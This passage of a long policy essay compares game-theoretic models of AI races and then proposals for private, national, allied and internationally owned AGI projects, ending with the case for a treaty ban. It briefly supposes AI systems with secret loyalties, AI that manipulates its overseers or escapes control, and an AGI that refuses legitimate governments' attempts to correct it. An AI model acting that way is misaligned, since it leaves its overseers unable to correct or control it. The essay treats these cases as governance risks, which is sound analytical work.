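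Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both start with the same safety level s, each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth nothing, so this adds εs to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. A team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever s is above ½. Both teams end up at s = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

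This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. If both chose total safety, both would be better off, with an expected payoff of ½ each instead of ¼. For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team case, halving the enmity leads both teams to choose total safety.

All of these models depend on the assumption that neglecting safety speeds up development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as fact that AGI is quicker and easier to develop without regard for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. The assumption seems right for testing before release, but it is weaker for safety work that also makes a product more reliable, because customers will pay for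 reliability.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information).

With private information, weaker teams take bigger risks. In the two-team case with e = 1, each team sets its safety at half its own capability.

With public information, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its capability lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e. Suppose e is 1 and the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The weaker team could drop every precaution and score 0.5, so the stronger team can win with a safety level of at most 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the runner-up had a capability of 0.7, the chance would be 90%. Halving the enmity in the first example doubles the leader's safety to 0.6, because the runner-up is no longer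 willing to drop every precaution.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might produce, with µ = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. Under private information, however, it can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

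More surprisingly, development in the race model is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then have no reason to gamble on catching up or to worry about a close rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports results from human players that are partly consistent with this. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also took account of their opponent's last move, which teams in the race model cannot do.

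### Developers that can respond to one another

That missing response matters a great deal for openness, because a rival has less to gain from breaking a truce if the other developer can see it speeding up and speed up in return.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate β.

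Whether the firms race depends mostly on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value it has in the model.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to hold the firms back, and they race.
- Above (1 − g)α, it is so large that a firm would slow down even against a rival that always raced, so permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium.
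- In between, racing and pacing (keeping capability level with safety) are both equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a hazard of 0.9, at which both firms would prefer pacing. A leader that slows down against a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing. The leader therefore races, although the difference is tiny and both firms end up worse off than if they had paced.

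If each firm can hide its newest models for a time L before releasing them, a firm that secretly races builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. At moderate levels of danger, pacing can be sustained only if L is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models shorten the delay, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

This reverses the 2013 result about information, even though both models concern information about capability. Teams in the race model can use this information only to decide how hard to race, while teams that make repeated choices can also use it to keep a bargain. Real developers release models several times a year and watch each other closely, so the newer model's assumption of repeated choices seems more realistic.

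The newer model still makes the optimistic assumption that firms know exactly how dangerous racing is. Firms that underestimate the danger could race when pacing would serve them better. In an earlier model by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too. When they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

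Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted harm to society. A developer's legal form could therefore matter, but only if the developer acts on its charter. A university or public benefit corporation that weighed public harm in its decisions would slow down in cases where an ordinary company would not.

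### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions don't always prevent harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two English rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but their restraint made no difference once he did.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general problem that applies to AI developers. Suppose several developers could each release a powerful model, and all want only what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of the release with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic developer then determines whether the model is released, even if the average estimate is accurate.

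If p is the chance that one developer wrongly goes ahead, the chance that at least one of N developers does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For example, suppose the true value of a release is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, but with four developers, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

The unilateralist's curse can arise without greed or rivalry, so replacing companies with nonprofits would not remove it. Requiring every member of a coalition project to consent before it releases a model creates the opposite problem. The most pessimistic member then decides, so the project will block some releases that would have been good.

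Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning, take a vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, the best threshold for acting rises from an estimated value of 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. They also warn that a vote among those able to carry out an initiative is skewed in its favour, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have developed that ability. A vote among AGI laboratories would be skewed in the same way.

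The usual objection is that acting alone has often turned out well in the past. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their rule would have improved the historical record, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply largely on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much. It would be a mistake to apply the rule equally to releasing a dangerous model and to reporting one, because civil checks on developers depend on people like Ellsberg.

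### More builders and more observers

The formula applies to both kinds of action. In an invented example, each developer independently has a 5% chance of making a reckless release. The chance that at least one does so is then 5% with one developer, about 23% with five (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 40% with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Suppose a developer has hidden a dangerous flaw, and one honest observer is enough to expose it. If each observer has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of exposure rises in the same way, to 23% with five observers and 40% with ten. If the observers are more capable and each has a 30% chance, the chance of exposure is 83% with five and 97% with ten.

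Both calculations assume that developers make mistakes independently. Developers that use similar data, hire from the same universities and read the same papers probably don't. A simple way to model this is to suppose that all developers make the same judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| Number of developers or observers | At least one reckless release: independent / half shared / fully shared | Flaw exposed: independent / half shared / fully shared |
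|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% / 5% / 5% | 30% / 30% / 30% |
| 5 | 23% / 14% / 5% | 83% / 57% / 30% |
| 10 | 40% / 23% / 5% | 97% / 64% / 30% |

When developers share the same judgement, it is less likely that any of them will be reckless, but they may all be reckless at once. The expected number of reckless releases by ten developers is 0.5 in all three cases. For detection, shared blind spots only do harm, because ten observers who miss the same things detect no more than one would.

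If developers also watch each other, each new one adds both a possible source of a reckless release and an observer who might stop one. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of attempting a reckless release, each of the others has a 30% chance of catching it in time to stop it, and all judgements are independent. The chance that at least one reckless release gets through is then 5% with one developer, 7% with three, 6% with five and 2% with ten. If each observer's chance of catching a release is only 5%, the risk with ten developers is 27%. Adding developers therefore reduces the risk only if they are good at catching one another and do so before the harm occurs. With an open-weight model, exposure often comes too late, since nobody can recall the copies.

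Observers also don't have to be developers. One developer watched by nine outsiders, each with the same 30% chance, gets a reckless release through about 0.2% of the time. On this arithmetic, the case for checking by several parties supports having many inspectors with good access, but gives little support to having many laboratories.

### Openness and the size of the lead

Inspectors need some openness, but it matters what a developer opens. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes 2017 as a time when open-source approaches still seemed to be gaining ground. Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that different kinds of openness have different effects.

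Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for present and future generations. He was more doubtful about sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities. Sharing them looked mostly beneficial in the short term, but it could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The leading developer might then lose the race if it used any safety method that caused delay or limited performance.

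Suppose a safety method takes six months. A developer with a one-year lead can use it and still finish first, but a developer whose rivals copy its work within weeks cannot. This is much the same mechanism as in the race model with public information, where a smaller gap means less safety. Competition may also reduce openness, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy and make public debate harder. It may therefore be hard to have several developers and keep them open.

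*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a more favourable result by taking openness to its limit. In this model, laboratories choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all of them.

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. For N racing laboratories, the required reduction in cumulative hazard is

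Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With Gan's numbers for three laboratories, this comes to 8.3% a month. A common rule that bound all three would require only r, or 0.25%, because the prize would go to one of them whatever the pace, and the rule would count the danger to all of them.

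If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying. Each laboratory's research would also advance the others' models and increase the danger they shared. Gan shows that laboratories would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

Bostrom's worry and Gan's result are compatible, because partial openness shrinks the lead but still leaves a prize for whoever has it, while complete openness removes the lead. Actual releases come late and leave out a lot, so Bostrom's case is probably more relevant. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals who would read the published findings. The only danger it includes is loss of control, so it ignores criminals who might misuse what the laboratories publish.

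### Rules, audits and prizes

Gan's comparison of different arrangements starts from a period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming human experts in every scientific field:

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 15 months | 81% |
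| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% and the 18 months are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the value of a head start so that three laboratories would choose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start reproduces the assumed speed.

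The row without a prize is the best formal support for noncommercial developers. A university or civil research group with no market to win should behave more like the laboratories in that row, unless it is racing for something else. But academics race to publish first, and a civil group may need to stay at the frontier to keep its donors.

The share of the danger attributed to the prize depends on which of the two causes one removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If laboratories first start counting all the harm their own research may cause, removing the prize then closes only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so Gan's average of 65% shouldn't be taken as a measurement of either.

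Safety rules that don't limit speed help less than one might expect. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk with three racers would fall from 75% to 54%, and the laboratories would put all their remaining computing power into research. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk to 63% if laboratories kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh are somewhat more optimistic about shared safety research. In their model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, although firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

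Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests this could be too pessimistic, because if audits revealed how fast each company was progressing, rivals could use them to maintain an agreement on pace. The laboratories in Gan's model cannot do this because they choose one research share for the whole period.

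The effect of the number of developers is less certain than the table suggests. If each extra laboratory adds its own danger, individual laboratories may race less as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among firms and finds that as the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. In this model, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

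In the model, mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can help in some settings, as can a cautious public developer that enters the market. The result for public developers counts against the claim that state alternatives always do worse, but it depends on the developer being cautious, which the model cannot guarantee.

### What the models leave out

In these models, a developer is a single decision-maker with a payoff, and there are no universities, company charters or constitutions. Anyone applying the models to the choice between civil and state developers has to guess how each kind of institution changes that payoff or affects what rivals can see.

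Models that treat a developer as a single decision-maker leave out its employees' ability to resign in protest, leak documents or refuse to run experiments. A developer that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers may have to listen to them. Employees can also push for speed if their shares gain value when the company wins.

In these models, a developer that causes a disaster loses what it stood to gain but pays no damages to anyone else. Legal liability would make recklessness less attractive for accidents whose damages a company could pay, but it would do little to deter risking a catastrophe that destroyed both the company and the courts.

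Neither model counts revenue from customers. In the race model, the winner takes everything at once. Gan's model includes customers who use computing power, but leaves the revenue from serving them out of the laboratories' payoffs. Hospitals and banks could reward safety well before anyone reaches AGI by refusing to buy unreliable systems. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all arms races. It points to alternatives such as shared safety tests, joint attempts to break each other's models, and agreements to spread very large profits more widely. An agreement to share profits would reduce the prize π in Gan's formula, and might lower enmity in the race model.

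**States.** A government can subsidise a laboratory, cut off its chips or take it over, but the laboratory models allow for none of this. Other models make states the players and leave out the laboratories. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a contest between the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two identical players, but acknowledges that private developers and smaller states may be players too. A common rule for American laboratories would look less attractive in a model that included both laboratories and states, because the rule could let a foreign rival catch up. Such a model would also have to allow for an agreement between the two governments.

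## Reasoned comparisons of private, national and multinational projects

Several writers have compared overall arrangements for AGI development, covering both laboratories and governments. They use argument and analogy, so they can weigh factors that are hard to express as payoffs in a formal model, such as legitimacy or the risk of a coup. No government is publicly known to run a frontier AGI project, so much of what they say about state and coalition projects is informed guesswork, as most of them admit.

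### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how merging the AGI projects of the United States and its allies into one would affect racing, power concentration and information security. Information security here mostly means preventing theft of a model's weights.

Merging Western companies' AGI projects would reduce racing between them, though perhaps by less than expected. Teams inside a single project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

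A merged project could either increase or reduce the American lead over China in the race to AGI. Pooling Western chips would speed up American development, and a larger lead might reduce racing by leaving more time to pause once AI was close to human level. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project. China might centralise its own development in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan.

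Even a large lead does not make AGI development safer unless the leader is willing to use it for safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader does so automatically. But Forethought points out that a government that had centralised AGI development to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

Forethought considers power concentration the biggest drawback of a merger. A single project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and there would be no equally expert rival with a reason to expose its malpractice. That would make it easier to give the AI a secret loyalty to one person or group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, since nobody else would be selling comparable ones, and this would leave everyone outside it weaker. A single project would probably also be closer to the White House than any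 one of five projects would, because there is only one president.

A well-designed project could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought replies that such limits would be policies, which are easier to reverse than competition, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. This is a good objection, but a milder form of it applies to private developers too, because one company could pull far ahead of the rest. If power is going to concentrate anyway, a merger adds less harm.

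On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. The American government could also secure several companies without merging them, or make high security a condition of doing business.

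Forethought considers the overall effect of centralising AGI development very unclear, but its tentative best guess is that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. That guess depends on regulators being able to control racing between Western companies, which looks doubtful when even the White House Accord sets no limit on speed. It also depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, a risk Forethought puts below 10%. Someone who put it at 50%, and thought centralising would halve it, could accept most of the analysis and still favour centralising.

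Forethought disputes the view that rising training costs make a merger inevitable, arguing that the market can support at least two projects if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments can also meet their national security needs through contracts, without taking over the projects.

Forethought also thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of each design matters more than the number of projects. It suggests some mixed designs. A central project could do only the pre-training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies. Or several companies could keep developing AGI, but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

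### Selling shares in AGI to the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes keeping AGI development in companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. The host government, most likely the American one, would still regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products. But it would promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes. To back up the promise, the companies could keep data centres and model weights in several countries.

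Bostrom gives two main reasons to expect this to work. Property and company law are old and widely respected, so they may withstand pressure better than an institution invented for AGI. Powerful people at home and abroad who own shares also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. A rival country that shares in the profits has somewhat less reason to race or sabotage, although Bostrom doubts that shares alone would make China give up its own projects.

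The model works with one AGI company or many, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. If there is one company, the government might subsidise it and impede its competitors. Bostrom also thinks that if AI advances very quickly, normal regulation will be too slow, so officials may have to work inside the company. The company would then be private mainly in the sense that its shareholders get the profits. The American government already has a lot of control over arms manufacturers that it doesn't own, because it is their main customer and decides who may see their secrets.

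Bostrom argues that this arrangement would be fairer to the world than a nationalised American project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts the Gini of global stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For the nationalised project, he assumes that all Americans have an equal stake and nobody else has any. If a share p of the world's people own everything equally, the Gini is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the Gini is about 0.96.

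The 0.96 follows directly from the assumptions, but the figure for stock ownership is a guess. Bostrom starts from the Gini of all wealth, 0.89, and raises it a little because financial assets are more concentrated. A check on this guess has to include all the people who own no shares. If a share p of people own some stock, and the Gini among those owners is g, then the Gini for everyone is

G = 1 − p(1 − g).

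Suppose that a quarter of the world's people own some stock, including through pension funds, and that the Gini among them is 0.8. G would then be 0.95, almost the same as for the nationalised project. For G to fall to 0.91, 45% of the world's people would have to own stock. These inputs are invented, but they show that the gap Bostrom found could easily disappear.

He has better arguments about money than this one. Many countries would tax the dividends and spend the proceeds on people who own nothing. If several companies competed, customers would also get some of the benefit through lower prices.

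Owning shares is also a poor measure of control. Bostrom sketches three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests giving some of the last class to founders. If founders held 1% of the shares in that class and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have

1,000 / (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91% of the votes.

Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. Even with one vote per share, a few fund managers would cast most people's votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom's comparison of fund managers to elected representatives is weak, because savers rarely choose a fund for how it votes and a rich saver counts for far more than a poor one.

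Buying a share also doesn't amount to consent, since the buyer has agreed at most to an investment. People who own no shares haven't agreed to anything, and a catastrophe would hurt them just as much. Bostrom replies that someone in a poor country would have even less say over an American state project or a privately held company, and that governments or charities could buy shares on that person's behalf. This is a fair reply for foreigners, but poorer Americans would go from one vote each to almost none.

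The protections for investors also weaken developers' accountability to voters by design, and that accountability is part of the case for civil developers. Bostrom suggests that foreign countries could hold cryptographic keys, and that enough of them acting together could shut down the company's American data centres if the US government broke its promises. This would help restrain a president who wanted to seize AGI for personal power, but it would equally restrain a newly elected government that wanted to tax AGI's profits heavily or take over a company after an accident.

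### A project run by one government

Bostrom's example of the opposite view is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Bostrom cites Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) for the idea of an American "Manhattan project for AI", which he describes, unsympathetically, as a plan to compete with a similar Chinese project for permanent dominance. The idea has some official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

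Security is the best argument for a single project. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs. Stopping a determined state adversary would require the fifth. Belfield also thinks companies could not afford the trillion-dollar computing cluster that Aschenbrenner speculates about, which would use 20% of American electricity. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could pause at a danger threshold without a less careful domestic rival overtaking it.

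Leader (2023), in *Charting a New Course*, makes a more democratic case, written after the boardroom crisis at OpenAI in late 2023. He argues that elected governments should build AGI themselves through a national agency, with a coalition of democracies setting common standards. The agency would have the speed of the Manhattan Project, the public enthusiasm of the Apollo programme and the openness of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. He gives universities a real part, which few of these proposals do. But he doesn't explain how a project could publish its research like ARPANET while keeping its model weights from rivals.

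Strong security would make openness much harder. Belfield describes windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, and vetting that covers a person's finances and sexual preferences. He expects these measures to slow research and drive staff away. Secrecy also keeps people from checking each other's claims, and Belfield thinks it contributed to Cold War panics such as America's imagined "missile gap".

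Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI, and asks how to make such a project safer if it does. She interviewed experts and proposes seven safeguards:

- protected channels for reporting danger and dissent
- rules for pausing
- a board with binding authority
- internal audit and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division that follows foreign projects and prepares for diplomatic crises
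- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research

The rules for pausing are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model in case it was manipulative. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The project would also stop at fixed points, such as before training and before internal use. Each time, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is acceptably safe. The work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models in time, so she expects pauses.

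These rules are stricter than the usual arrangement in a company, where a chief executive can overrule a worried engineer. But they are only a proposal. Congress would have to give the board its legal powers, and existing law may not protect people who use the dissent channels. The president could order a pause, but it is less clear who could enforce one against a president who wanted to continue. Forethought's doubt about whether checks would survive the project's success applies fully here.

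The Genesis Mission is the closest the United States has come to a national project. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform on the federal government's scientific data. According to TechInformed, the department will use the platform to train models for science and run robotic laboratories. The Department of Energy (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

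ASME's *White House Announces ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* says that the mission will coordinate the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories with universities and others. It therefore looks more like a large research programme than a takeover of the AI companies, and it is not an AGI project, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. But it gives the government data, computers and an organisation that it could redirect towards AGI later.

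### A public developer alongside the companies

A government can also build AI without having a monopoly on it. *Build AI by the People, for the People*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, calls for a government-funded programme to develop reusable models under political oversight. Small businesses and nonprofits could build on these models. The government would only have to make the models, not its own chips or consumer products.

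The essay considers a cheaper option, in which the government buys or licenses models from companies. It rejects this because the public would still not know how the companies had trained the models and could not direct the training. It also argues that universities and nonprofits cannot meet this need, because they depend on donors and leaders who may change their minds, as OpenAI's retreat from its nonprofit origins shows. This counts against the view that civil research groups are naturally reliable guardians of the public interest. A public agency depends on politicians, who may also change their minds, but voters have some influence over them.

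The essay concedes that public AI could be worse and arrive more slowly, but argues that wider access would be worth it. When it appeared, a leading model cost upwards of $100 million to train, and Belfield expected that to rise to between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. A public developer at the frontier was plausible at $100 million, but at the forecast cost it would need spending on the scale of a major weapons programme. A developer with a modest budget would produce something more like Apertus, the publicly funded Swiss model, which would still be useful for research and public services but would have little influence on how companies build AGI.

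### Several governments together

Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which one American company leads, allies contribute money and parts, and those who pay more get more. (He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.) He ranks three designs on seven properties, where 1 is best:

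| Property | What it means | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People can accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves cannot take the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | The project releases nothing before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of provoking a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
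| Not prone to misuse | The developer is unlikely to use AI against people's rights or democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a real chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Universities and civil research groups have no column, because Belfield thinks they can no longer afford frontier training. Companies rank above a national project on four of the seven properties. Belfield favours neither, so this gives some support to the case for private developers. But companies come last on safety, legitimacy and security. The ranks are Belfield's judgements and don't show how much the designs differ.

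The allied project's many first-place rankings depend on several governments having real influence over it, and Belfield's own details make that doubtful. He expects the American government to make the final decisions, and he would put the computers in the United States under American guard. Allies could complain or leave, but leaving is a weak threat once they have paid and the model exists. They have more bargaining power at the start, because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply equipment and chips that the United States needs.

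Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project intended to give the allies lasting power. The design borrows from Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. Members invested money, received a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system. The United States dominated at first, but other members later gained influence.

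The founding members of MacAskill's proposed project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan off this list, although it makes the most advanced chips, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Countries outside the project that also stopped frontier training would share 10% of the equity and get cheap access to the models. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI.

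The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including what values to train into the model and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision. MacAskill would also split the encrypted weights between the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. He would give every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

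These physical controls are the main improvement on Belfield's plan, since they would still work if the United States broke the treaty. But MacAskill would split the weights only if that proved technically feasible, and half the data centres would be on American soil. Also, if any one founder could use the switches alone, the most nervous member could stop the project.

The coalition would be only a little more representative than a single country. Its nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people, so even if all their citizens had equal stakes, the global Gini coefficient for those stakes would be about 0.91, the same as Bostrom's estimate for stock ownership. MacAskill calls the membership unjust to most of the world but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. He thinks a coalition is probably the best feasible option, but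 worries that it could be bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

This answer differs from the one Forethought gave in 2024, partly because it addresses a different danger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AGI improved itself so quickly that the first project to build it became far stronger than everyone else. The project's board would decide whom the AGI obeyed. With a large enough lead, the project could automate most of an economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up. Its board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it.

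If that could happen, Forethought argues, a group of democratic governments should be in charge. Company boards were never meant to exercise political power, and a chief executive might ignore the board once AGI arrived. If one of the governments turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. Forethought also wants the arrangement to expire after a fixed time, so that people can design something better with AGI's help.

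It accepts a small coalition because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This argument holds only if each tenfold increase matters equally. If every person matters equally, the second step is much larger, because it adds billions of people rather than a hundred million.

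Forethought says that the scenario makes these features more desirable, but it doesn't claim to settle what is best overall. It also says that a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. This favors private development, at least if the government that steps in remains democratic. But Forethought expects such a takeover to be rushed and to include no foreign partners.

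### Rejecting the choice

All these designs assume that somebody should build AGI. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that the public should first decide whether anyone should. AGI could change everyone's life, and a few people at a few companies are choosing to pursue it. They say societies can refuse a technology, as they did with human cloning.

Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that asks the public how its model should behave still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. When investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, Lazar and Pascal expect the investors' interests to prevail in any serious conflict, whatever the company's legal form. If a democracy did choose to develop AGI, they would want strong oversight and a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

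They also think that AGI could end democracy without a coup. If it were better than humans at writing and enforcing rules, people would be strongly tempted to let it govern workplaces and agencies, and eventually set society's priorities. People who supervise automated systems tend to stop paying attention, so those formally in control might have little real influence. This objection applies equally to universities, elected governments and companies, because the danger comes from how people would use a successful AGI.

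An AGI that reliably obeyed its operators would create another danger, that someone could abuse it. This danger would last as long as the AGI did, because every change of operator brings a new chance of a tyrant, whereas the danger of AI escaping control should fall once researchers learn how to prevent it. Laws about who may use the AGI would be hard to enforce against the people using it. One response is to build AGI that refuses to help anyone seize power, much as a constitutional court or an independent university resists political orders. But an AGI able to refuse a tyrant might also refuse a legitimate government trying to correct the AGI's mistakes.

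Supporters of a treaty ban would stop development before either danger arose. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. He sees no prospect of a technical method for controlling such systems. One careful developer wouldn't help much, since a competitor could go ahead anyway.

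Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large data centres use as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect them. Countries in the agreement could use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone who broke it. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make enforcement impossible within a few years.

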